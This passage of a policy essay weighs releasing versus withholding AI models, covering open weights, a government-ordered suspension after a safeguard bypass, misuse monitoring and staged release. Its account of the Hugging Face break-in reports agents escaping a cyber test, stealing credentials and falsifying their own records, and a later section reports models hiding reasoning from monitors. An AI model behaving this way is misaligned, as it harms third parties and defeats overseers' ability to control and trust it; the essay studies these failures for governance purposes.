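| Release reversibly, learn the truth, then decide | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Waiting yields 7 in the second period because the model is released only if it is beneficial, which happens 70% of the time and earns 10. Compared with an irreversible release, waiting gives up 2.5 in the first period and avoids an average loss of 4.5 in the second, so its option value is 2. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke stated the general rule that one should commit to an irreversible project only when delaying it would lose more than the expected value of what one would learn.

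A reversible release does best because the developer earns something while it learns. It may also learn more, since a month with real customers can reveal uses that another month of laboratory tests would miss. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly argues that a company adopting AI can learn things about its own operations from a limited trial that it would never discover by waiting.

The last row of the table matters most to a cautious developer. Waiting without learning anything is worth half as much as releasing irreversibly at once, so irreversibility justifies a delay only if the delay brings knowledge or better safeguards.

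An imperfect test can still justify waiting. If a test never rejects a beneficial model but catches only some harmful ones, waiting is worth 2.5 plus 4.5 times the share it catches. Waiting is then better than an irreversible release if the test catches more than about 56% of harmful models. Safeguards can also justify a delay, even if nobody learns which kind of model it is. If engineers use the first period to reduce the possible loss from 15 to 6, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6, or 5.2, slightly more than the 5 from an irreversible release. A board that votes to delay should therefore name the test or safeguard it is waiting for. If it can't, it is probably choosing the option in the last row.

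Option value can also matter less than getting the basic estimates right. With a 90% chance that the model is beneficial, an irreversible release would be worth 15 and waiting only 9, even if waiting revealed for certain whether the model was beneficial. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

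### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI faced this choice in 2025, when it planned to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In July, after one postponement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release indefinitely to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to Silicon UK. The company published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the model to ignore its safety rules, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

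OpenAI therefore wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if experts retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even versions retrained for biology or cyberattacks were, on average, less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

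On biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek. On the cyber tests, no version beat o3, and every model failed completely in simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. An internal OpenAI advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either field.

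This delay at least produced the kind of knowledge that can justify waiting, though outsiders can't tell how much of the testing took place after the July announcement. The company was also judging its own model. Wallace and colleagues call their results noisy and accept that a stronger effort might have drawn more capability out of the model. But they did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

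Testing before release cannot cover attack methods that nobody has invented yet. If someone discovers a new method next year, the developer of a hosted model can respond, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. A test result that is good enough for a hosted release may therefore not be good enough for releasing the weights.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single large step. Withdrawing a hosted model takes an ability away from its users, but published weights remain available and become part of the baseline against which the next developer measures marginal risk. A reviewer of open weights should therefore consider total danger as well as marginal risk.

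Releasing a model's weights may be permanent, but the effects can fade. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how much the effects would fade on their own and how much people could undo them. An open model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous as long as there is no vaccine or treatment. The case for delaying the release of weights is therefore stronger for biology than for most kinds of hacking.

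### Opening weights in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open weights come with "no undo button". It proposes tiers of access rather than an end to open weights, with a model becoming more open as the evidence of its safety improves. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crosses a danger threshold but would clearly help science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank share sensitive records. Other researchers could work with the model in a closed environment, or sandbox, without receiving the weights.

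Their main argument is about inconsistency between companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek freely published a model that did better on general tests of ability. This shows that one company's caution may achieve little without a shared standard, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous, because the tests of ability and of danger were different. Özcan and colleagues welcomed OpenAI's delay as a possible precedent but pointed out that it was voluntary, followed the company's own rules and had no outside oversight.

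Licences are a poor alternative to tiers because developers struggle to enforce them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. Safeguards built into the weights, such as resistance to retraining or the removal of dangerous knowledge, are at an early stage.

The tiers differ in how much a developer can undo. A developer can close a sandbox in an afternoon. It can also ask approved researchers to delete their copies, but one dishonest or careless researcher can make the weights public. The comparison with medical databases is weak here because a stolen model can harm anyone, whereas a stolen patient record harms the people it describes. Approved downloads therefore make sense if a leak would be bad but tolerable. If a leak could be catastrophic, the developer should offer no more than sandbox access.

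Tiers also exclude some people: independent researchers without a university post may fail a credentials check, and a sandbox doesn't let a hospital run the model on its own machines. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They also admit that the tiers need continuing money and staff. Still, the worked example supports some version of their plan. A developer that hosts a model first and publishes the weights only if all goes well can do better than one that waits, provided hosting does more good than harm on average. But hosted use can't show everything people would do after removing the safeguards, so the developer would still need worst-case tests before publishing.

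### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An American government order in June 2026 showed the drawbacks of undoing a hosted release. Anthropic had launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

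At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

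The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off access to Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) published a log from a program that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The model last responded at 9:57 p.m. and was unavailable by 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

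Anthropic obeyed but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that such a finding should not lead to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It thought applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that never fail. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

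The models returned in stages:

- **26 June:** The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the export controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own platforms. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards.

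The public had access to Fable for little more than three days, then lost it for nearly three weeks, and the model came back with new restrictions. Anthropic trained an additional filter that, by its own account, stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable had also begun to refuse basic biology questions.

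Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help officials test both. It promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work an attack would take and how easily others could find the method. An agreed scale might have helped both sides decide on 12 June whether a recall was necessary.

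### Whether the recall was worth it

Anthropic's strongest argument is that the bypass added almost no marginal risk. It reports that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, the suspension took a useful model away from millions of people without making anyone much safer. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a lot of revenue at stake. It also reports that researchers at a government testing centre found both its old and new safeguards extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of their view.

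The government's position is easier to defend as a decision under uncertainty. On the first evening, officials may not have known whether the Amazon method was an isolated trick or a sign that the safeguards would fail more widely. If it was a sign of wider failure, a short suspension would have kept the government's options open while experts investigated. That reasoning weakens each day after the experts have an answer. It also doesn't explain an order based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

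Much of the disruption fell on people who had no part in the dispute. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have built Fable into sales systems, programming tools and automated agents without keeping track of every connection. Those companies had to find the connections and switch to another model, and some first had to check whether their contracts and industry rules allowed the change. For a clinic's technician who relied on Mythos, losing access would have been more than an inconvenience. Whether a developer wrongs such users by cutting them off depends partly on what it promised them.

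A developer can make future recalls less disruptive by learning more about its users beforehand. Anthropic had to recall its model from everyone or no one because it couldn't tell which users the order covered. If it had already verified the organisations that used the model for defence, it could at least have asked the government to exempt them. Users would have less privacy, however, because they would have to identify themselves before anything had gone wrong.

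An earlier case was much less disruptive. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and brought back an earlier version. Customers kept a familiar product, and nobody had to negotiate with a government. Undoing a release is therefore easiest when the developer keeps the previous model running and customers have had little time to build on the new one.

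The power to withdraw a model is not enough to make its release reversible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions counts as an option only if the person deciding has a credible right to choose later, a limit on what they can lose before then, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A company whose income depends on a hosted model may have the right to withdraw it but no real decision to make. According to Bove, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He may have been right about the bypass, but a developer that would never withdraw a model shouldn't use its power to do so as an argument for releasing it.

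### What a recall leaves behind

Switching off a model stops new requests but doesn't erase the old answers. An extortionist who has already used the model still has the list of flaws and the attack code. Someone may also have used thousands of its answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation, and the imitation will keep running on their own machines. Anna's injury is permanent, whatever the developer does. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could restore the old version but couldn't reverse what a user had already done in response to the new version's encouraging answers.

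The worked example values reversible release at 9.5 because it assumes that withdrawing a harmful model ends the harm completely. If harm of r continues through the second period, the value falls to 9.5 − 0.3r. At r = 15 the recall achieves nothing, and the release is worth 5, the same as an irreversible one. Waiting and learning, worth 7, becomes better than hosted access once r exceeds about 8.3, which means that more than about 55% of the harm would continue after the recall.

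That share depends on the kind of misuse. Ending access removes most of the model's help for a criminal who needs it to guide every step of a break-in, but none for one who needed a single piece of information and already has it. Developers can reduce the remaining harm by warning the owners of systems that the model helped to attack and by limiting how many answers one customer can collect. They also have to notice the misuse in time, or the harm will continue through both periods.

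### What a delay cannot give back

Withholding has irreversible effects too. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a company delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody can have that oil during those five years. He therefore thinks people who stress irreversibility usually mean something narrower. They may want to preserve flexibility until they know more, which is the idea behind option value, or they may mean the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species.

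Deaths during a delay fit the second meaning. A hospital that receives a defensive model in June may prevent more attacks that year than anyone expected, but this doesn't compensate a patient who died after an attack in May. The June suspension also withheld Mythos from the Glasswing partners for at least two weeks. Intruders they would have stopped in that time may have stolen records that nobody can make private again.

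In the worked example, waiting earns nothing in the first period. It can also reduce what the model achieves later. Intruders may use the first period to copy passwords and hide in the clinics' systems, so the model does less good when it arrives. If the model's gain in the second period falls from 10 to g, waiting is worth 0.7g. If the delay destroys more than about 29% of the later benefit, so that g is below about 7.1, even an irreversible release at the start is better than waiting to learn the whole truth.

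Climate policy involves a similar conflict. The OECD notes that governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but may also be unable to reverse the damage if they wait for better science. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when knowledge arrives quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and sudden damage is close. Most realistic estimates support acting early on climate.

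That verdict doesn't apply to AI, where either choice may cause the sudden damage, but the two speeds are still useful. If a two-week test could show whether a model helps people make a pathogen, the developer should wait for the result, because few benefits disappear in two weeks and a pandemic could kill millions. If criminals are breaking into clinics every day and the only planned study would take a year, the developer should look for a way to give the clinics' defenders access now that it can later withdraw.

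## Checking whether the harm would be seen

A developer that can withdraw a model still has to know that the model is doing harm. When the extortionist breaks into Anna's clinic, the staff will soon realise that somebody is in their systems. But they may never find out that he used a model, or whose model it was, so the developer could go on serving him for months.

A reviewer should therefore ask separately whether anyone notices the harm, whether anyone can trace it to the model, whether the developer finds out, and whether people outside the company find out. In an invented example, victims notice 80% of break-ins, investigators trace half of those to the model, and they tell the developer about 90% of the ones they trace. The developer then learns of 36% of the break-ins (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) and has no warning of the other 64%, even if it can switch the model off instantly.

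The usual answers differ for each kind of access:

| Question | Open weights | Hosted access | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone notice the harm? | Victims may | Victims may, and the developer may notice the preparations | Victims may, and so may the developer if it monitors its own tests |
| Can anyone trace it to the model? | Seldom, unless investigators recover the attacker's tools | Often, if the developer can match its records to the attack | The developer can, but victims usually need its help |
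| Does the developer find out? | Only if somebody tells it | Often, unless the user gets past its monitoring | Only if warnings reach the people in charge |
| Do outsiders find out? | If a victim or an investigator publishes the evidence | Mostly from the developer's own reports | Only if the developer, a victim or an employee speaks up |

When a model's weights are open, evidence of misuse has to come from investigating attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Such investigations can reveal misuse of any company's model, but attack code doesn't identify the model that helped write it. When Google announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, it could say only that it believed the attacker had developed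 the exploit with AI.

### What hosted monitoring finds

A developer that hosts a model can sometimes see an attack while the attacker is still planning it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake dating apps to Russian espionage. In the espionage case, the company's investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack. An investigator working for one victim would have struggled to compile that list, which is useful for warning the other organisations.

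The companies publish some figures, but they count different things. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, and a network can include many accounts. In October 2026 OpenAI banned groups of Russian and Iranian accounts without disclosing how many there were, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. Nobody can use these figures to rank the companies or to work out how common misuse is.

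Some misuse becomes visible only across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer might also produce. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in the charge, but the figures still show why a developer has to look for patterns across accounts as well as checking each one.

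Monitoring also has to be fast. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, including a French retail chain. The key belonged to a legitimate business, so checking the account holder's identity would not have exposed them. In another case, attackers went from first access to stealing large amounts of data in hours. A developer that reviews suspicious accounts once a week would discover such a theft only after it was over.

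A stricter filter catches more misuse but also flags more honest users. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a service's 10 million users intend to do harm. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 harmful users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged user in twelve is dangerous. If the developer bans them all, it will cut off many defenders whose work resembles an attack. If it investigates each one, it will need a large staff, and the dangerous users will keep their access in the meantime.

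### The cases that nobody reports

Published misuse reports describe what the developer caught, and careless people are easier to catch. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught. Operators who wrote their own reports would have left OpenAI with less evidence.

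A rising number of bans can mean that misuse has increased or that detection has improved. Finding little or no misuse is just as ambiguous. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, and it credits their safeguards for greatly reducing the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. But by the end of August the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about two months, and Mythos was available only to selected partners. The safeguards may have worked, criminals may not yet have tried to misuse the models, or some misuse may have gone undetected.

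Misuse can also involve several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different stages of their work. Each developer's records may then contain only a harmless-looking part of the plan, such as a request to translate an email or write a short program.

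A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists several ways the company finds misuse, including detection tools and information from outside partners. Suppose, again with invented figures, that automatic tools find 60 abusive accounts and outside partners separately find 50, with 30 accounts on both lists. The tools found 30 of the partners' 50 accounts, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all abusive accounts, there are about 100 in total. The two methods together found 80, so about 20 remain unseen.

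Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see. It works only if the two searches are independent. Both searches here will tend to find clumsy users, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed accounts too low. As a second check, a developer can have testers imitate abusive customers and count how many of them its monitoring catches. The testers can imitate only the methods they know about. Still, reviewers would learn more from an imperfect figure for missed cases than from another list of successes.

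Records of misuse can also exaggerate the harm. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for despite having played no part in them. While investigating a scam network in Cambodia, OpenAI found conversations about victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify these accounts or establish the total losses. Such conversations are evidence of what criminals want, but investigators need other sources to learn what they achieved.

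### Harm that no single conversation shows

Some harm develops too slowly for a misuse filter to detect. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every evening and gradually stop calling his friends. Every conversation is friendly and breaks no rule. The harm is that he no longer calls his friends, and the developer has no record of that.

Counting a user's hours with a chatbot wouldn't show whether it made him lonelier, because loneliness may be the reason he uses it more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which nearly 1,000 people were randomly assigned to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT. People who used it more each day also reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so this result can't show which caused which. To find out, a developer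 would have to limit use for a randomly chosen group, continue the study for months and ask participants about their lives offline.

A sudden change is much easier to notice. Users recognised the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update within days because a familiar product had changed for everybody at once. If the model had flattered people from the start, they would have had no earlier version to compare it with. The same difficulty affects political influence. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI can count them, but its records don't show how many readers changed their minds.

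When a model's weights are open, nobody can count the hours people spend using it. Someone could build a chatbot companion on the model and sell it to teenagers, and the original developer might first learn of it from news reports. Doctors, schools and survey researchers would have to detect any increase in dependence, and they would find it hard to separate one model's effect from everything else in young people's lives.

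### Learning from real use

OpenAI has long argued that it has to release models to learn how to make them safe. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that laboratory research has limits because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore proposed to release new systems, with safeguards, to a steadily growing group of people, and to improve the systems as it learned from their use. It added that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

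The statistics of rare events support part of this argument. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a laboratory test with 300 people would miss the problem 97% of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Real users also do things that few testers would think of, such as writing a spy's progress reports.

But an experiment on the public makes the public bear the risk. Volunteers in a medical trial know they are taking part, researchers watch them for side effects, and an independent committee can stop the trial. Most chatbot customers have only accepted the terms of service, and Anna has not accepted anything. The developer earns money from the experiment and decides when to end it.

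OpenAI could reply that if it kept a model back until laboratory tests were complete, everyone would eventually meet a more capable system with no experience of its predecessors. That is a reasonable point about the pace of change, but it doesn't justify releasing to everyone at once. In the example above, releasing the model to 30,000 people would harm about three of them, while releasing it to 100 million would harm about 10,000. The smaller release would probably still reveal the problem, though later and less reliably than the larger one, and with a tiny fraction of the harm.

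The argument also depends on whether the developer is trying to learn about harm. A company that releases a companion chatbot and measures only subscriptions will not learn whether the chatbot harms its users. Before a board accepts learning as a reason for release, it should ask which harm the developer will measure, how soon a result could appear, and what result would lead the developer to withdraw the model. It should also ask whether paid volunteers who know the risks could supply the same information.

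### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began when agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that the company had never intended to release.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, accessed some internal data and copied four private collections of code. They also used Hugging Face users' login details, took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used an account at another, unnamed organisation. The agents targeted OpenAI's own research systems as well. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

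The harm came to light slowly, and the victim saw it before the developer did:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced the activity to a cyber test but advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- **5 July:** OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. The tests resumed two days later.
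- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It had told the police and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask about its own data.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own network led it to investigate.
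- **20 July:** OpenAI found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced, realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to suspect its own models, and only one more to announce it. Most of the delay came from failing to recognise the harm, because the alert that led OpenAI to the answer was about a separate intrusion into its own network. Tracing the attack required records from both companies. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder and replaced the stolen login details, OpenAI would have found it harder to make the connection.

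The delay is harder to excuse because there were warnings in May and June. Some people at the company had noticed something wrong, but the leaders handling the July shutdown did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. A board that asks whether a developer monitors its internal models should therefore also ask who receives the alerts and whether that person can stop a test.

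OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, this withheld model ran under weaker supervision than the models the company sells. Researchers have a reason to turn safeguards off when measuring a model's full ability, but they then need stronger barriers around the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and promises more isolated test environments and more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

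Outside investigators had unusual access but still saw only part of what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

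The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. The investigators found this in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. A complete log can therefore be inaccurate, so a developer needs copies that its models can't alter.

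OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove unpublished information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting. Their findings are more credible than a company's account of itself, but they didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for that information.

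The break-in wasn't an isolated case. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents across all the major developers, and it wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Otherwise, only the companies would know about most incidents, since few have a victim like Hugging Face that is able to detect the attack and willing to announce it.

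None of this shows that OpenAI should have released the model, because developers also test models before a release, and the same accident could have happened then. The danger came from building a capable model and running it with weak barriers. It counts against withholding only if withholding leads the company to use the model for longer, or with less supervision, than it would if outsiders also had access. A reviewer should estimate the harm from internal use under both choices and count the difference.

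### Employees who doubt their own models

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed some internal models could be released safely. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

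Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply was more relevant to the choice between release and withholding. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The Hugging Face break-in supports this. The reply also undermines any claim, by Anthropic or anyone else, that not selling a dangerous model is enough to deal with it. If the employees are right that nobody can reliably control these models, the companies need to justify running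 them at all.

The Axios account has clear limits as evidence. Its sources are anonymous and don't say which models they mean, and two dozen people can't show how common their view is in companies with thousands of employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Yet insiders are among the few who can observe an unreleased model, and their account doesn't come from the companies' publicity departments. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Public testimony would let others question them and compare their claims with the test results.

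### Risks inside the company

Before these events, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had described two dangers of internal use in its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). In the first, a company uses its models to do more and more of its AI research, and a model with aims of its own exploits that position. It might weaken its successor's safeguards or gain access to more computers, and each generation would help build the next before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

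The other danger comes from the people in charge, whose research lead could grow into economic and even political power before any competitor or government noticed. A public release would at least show outsiders roughly what the company's models can do. If the company keeps its best model internal, outsiders may judge the company by an older product.

Apollo's report was mainly an argument about what could happen. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that internal models can act outside their instructions and that their developer may not notice for days, which makes loss of control more plausible. The break-in isn't evidence about whether companies are secretly gaining power. This is hard to test from outside, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the lack of evidence as reassuring or damning.

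A developer could remedy this without a public release, by telling a regulator what its best internal model can do and what work it is doing, and by letting independent testers examine it. Some laws now cover internal use as well. But a detailed description of a model's abilities could help rivals, or help thieves work out what is worth stealing, so the most sensitive details may have to go only to a small group.

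### What silence is worth

Supporters of a release often point out that months have passed without any reported harm. How much this proves depends on how likely a report would have been if the model were harmful. Let h be the chance, judged beforehand, that the model does more harm than good, and d the chance that a harmful model would have led to a report by now. If a beneficial model would produce no such report, then after a period of silence:

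chance that the model is harmful = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

With the 30% chance of harm from the earlier two-period example, silence has the following effect:

| Chance that a harmful model would have led to a report | Chance that the model is harmful, given silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

A few months without signs of harm from a hosted model can be good evidence about the kinds of misuse that monitoring catches, such as one customer repeatedly asking for attack code. It is poor evidence about emotional dependence or misuse spread across several companies' models. A developer should therefore count its ability to withdraw a hosted model as an advantage only against harm it would notice in time to stop.

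Access for selected partners is easier to follow up, because the developer can ask every partner what happened. But a few dozen careful organisations may never encounter a harm that affects one user in 10,000, and they are unlikely to include an extortionist, so the developer can learn little from their good experience about what the public would do. Vetted defenders who use a model with fewer safeguards also leave records that look like an attack, so the developer may need to ask them why they ran a test before it can interpret what they did.

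A lack of reported harm after a release is weakest as evidence of safety when the weights are open. A promise to watch for misuse should therefore count for very little in favour of publishing weights, and the decision has to rest on worst-case tests and on what investigators learn from real attacks. Difficulty in seeing misuse doesn't alone rule out publishing. If experts have tried hard to make a model dangerous and failed, there is less harm to miss. Publishing the weights also lets anyone examine them for flaws the developer overlooked.

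A lack of reported harm can also mislead when a model is withheld, because the people harmed, like those harmed by a drug's delay, are hard to trace. The developer can see some of this harm by asking its partners how many serious flaws they have found with the model and how many of those their existing tools had missed. It also has to monitor its own internal use for harm at least as closely as it would monitor paying customers. If it does neither, it has hardly tested its belief that withholding is safe.

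## Designing a staged release

Staged release is meant to let a developer correct some mistakes while they are still small, by watching a small group of users before admitting a larger one. Dividing a launch into stages doesn't protect anyone by itself. The developer has to decide what to expand at each stage, who gets the model first, how long each stage lasts, what evidence justifies moving to the next, and what would justify returning to an earlier one.

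### What changes from stage to stage

A developer can stage a release by size, publishing a small version of the model first and larger versions later. This shows how the danger grows as the model improves. It can also stage by users, keeping the model the same but giving more people access over time, which shows what real users do with it. Or it can stage by capability, giving many people the model but blocking its most dangerous abilities for everyone except users the developer has vetted. The developer then learns whether its safeguards can distinguish defenders from attackers.

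### GPT-2, staged by size

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It held back the others because it feared people would use them to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement.

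OpenAI and its partners used the time to measure what each larger version added. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase in size therefore made little difference to credibility, which was a good reason to release the full model once the 774-million version was public.

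A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their causes. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but didn't consider it accurate enough to rely on alone. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it couldn't tell how much there was because it had no way to monitor how people used the published weights.

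Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to attract attention. The announcement did produce headlines about a model too dangerous to release, and in hindsight GPT-2 itself looks to have posed little danger. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. The headlines are weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere warning would have attracted publicity too.

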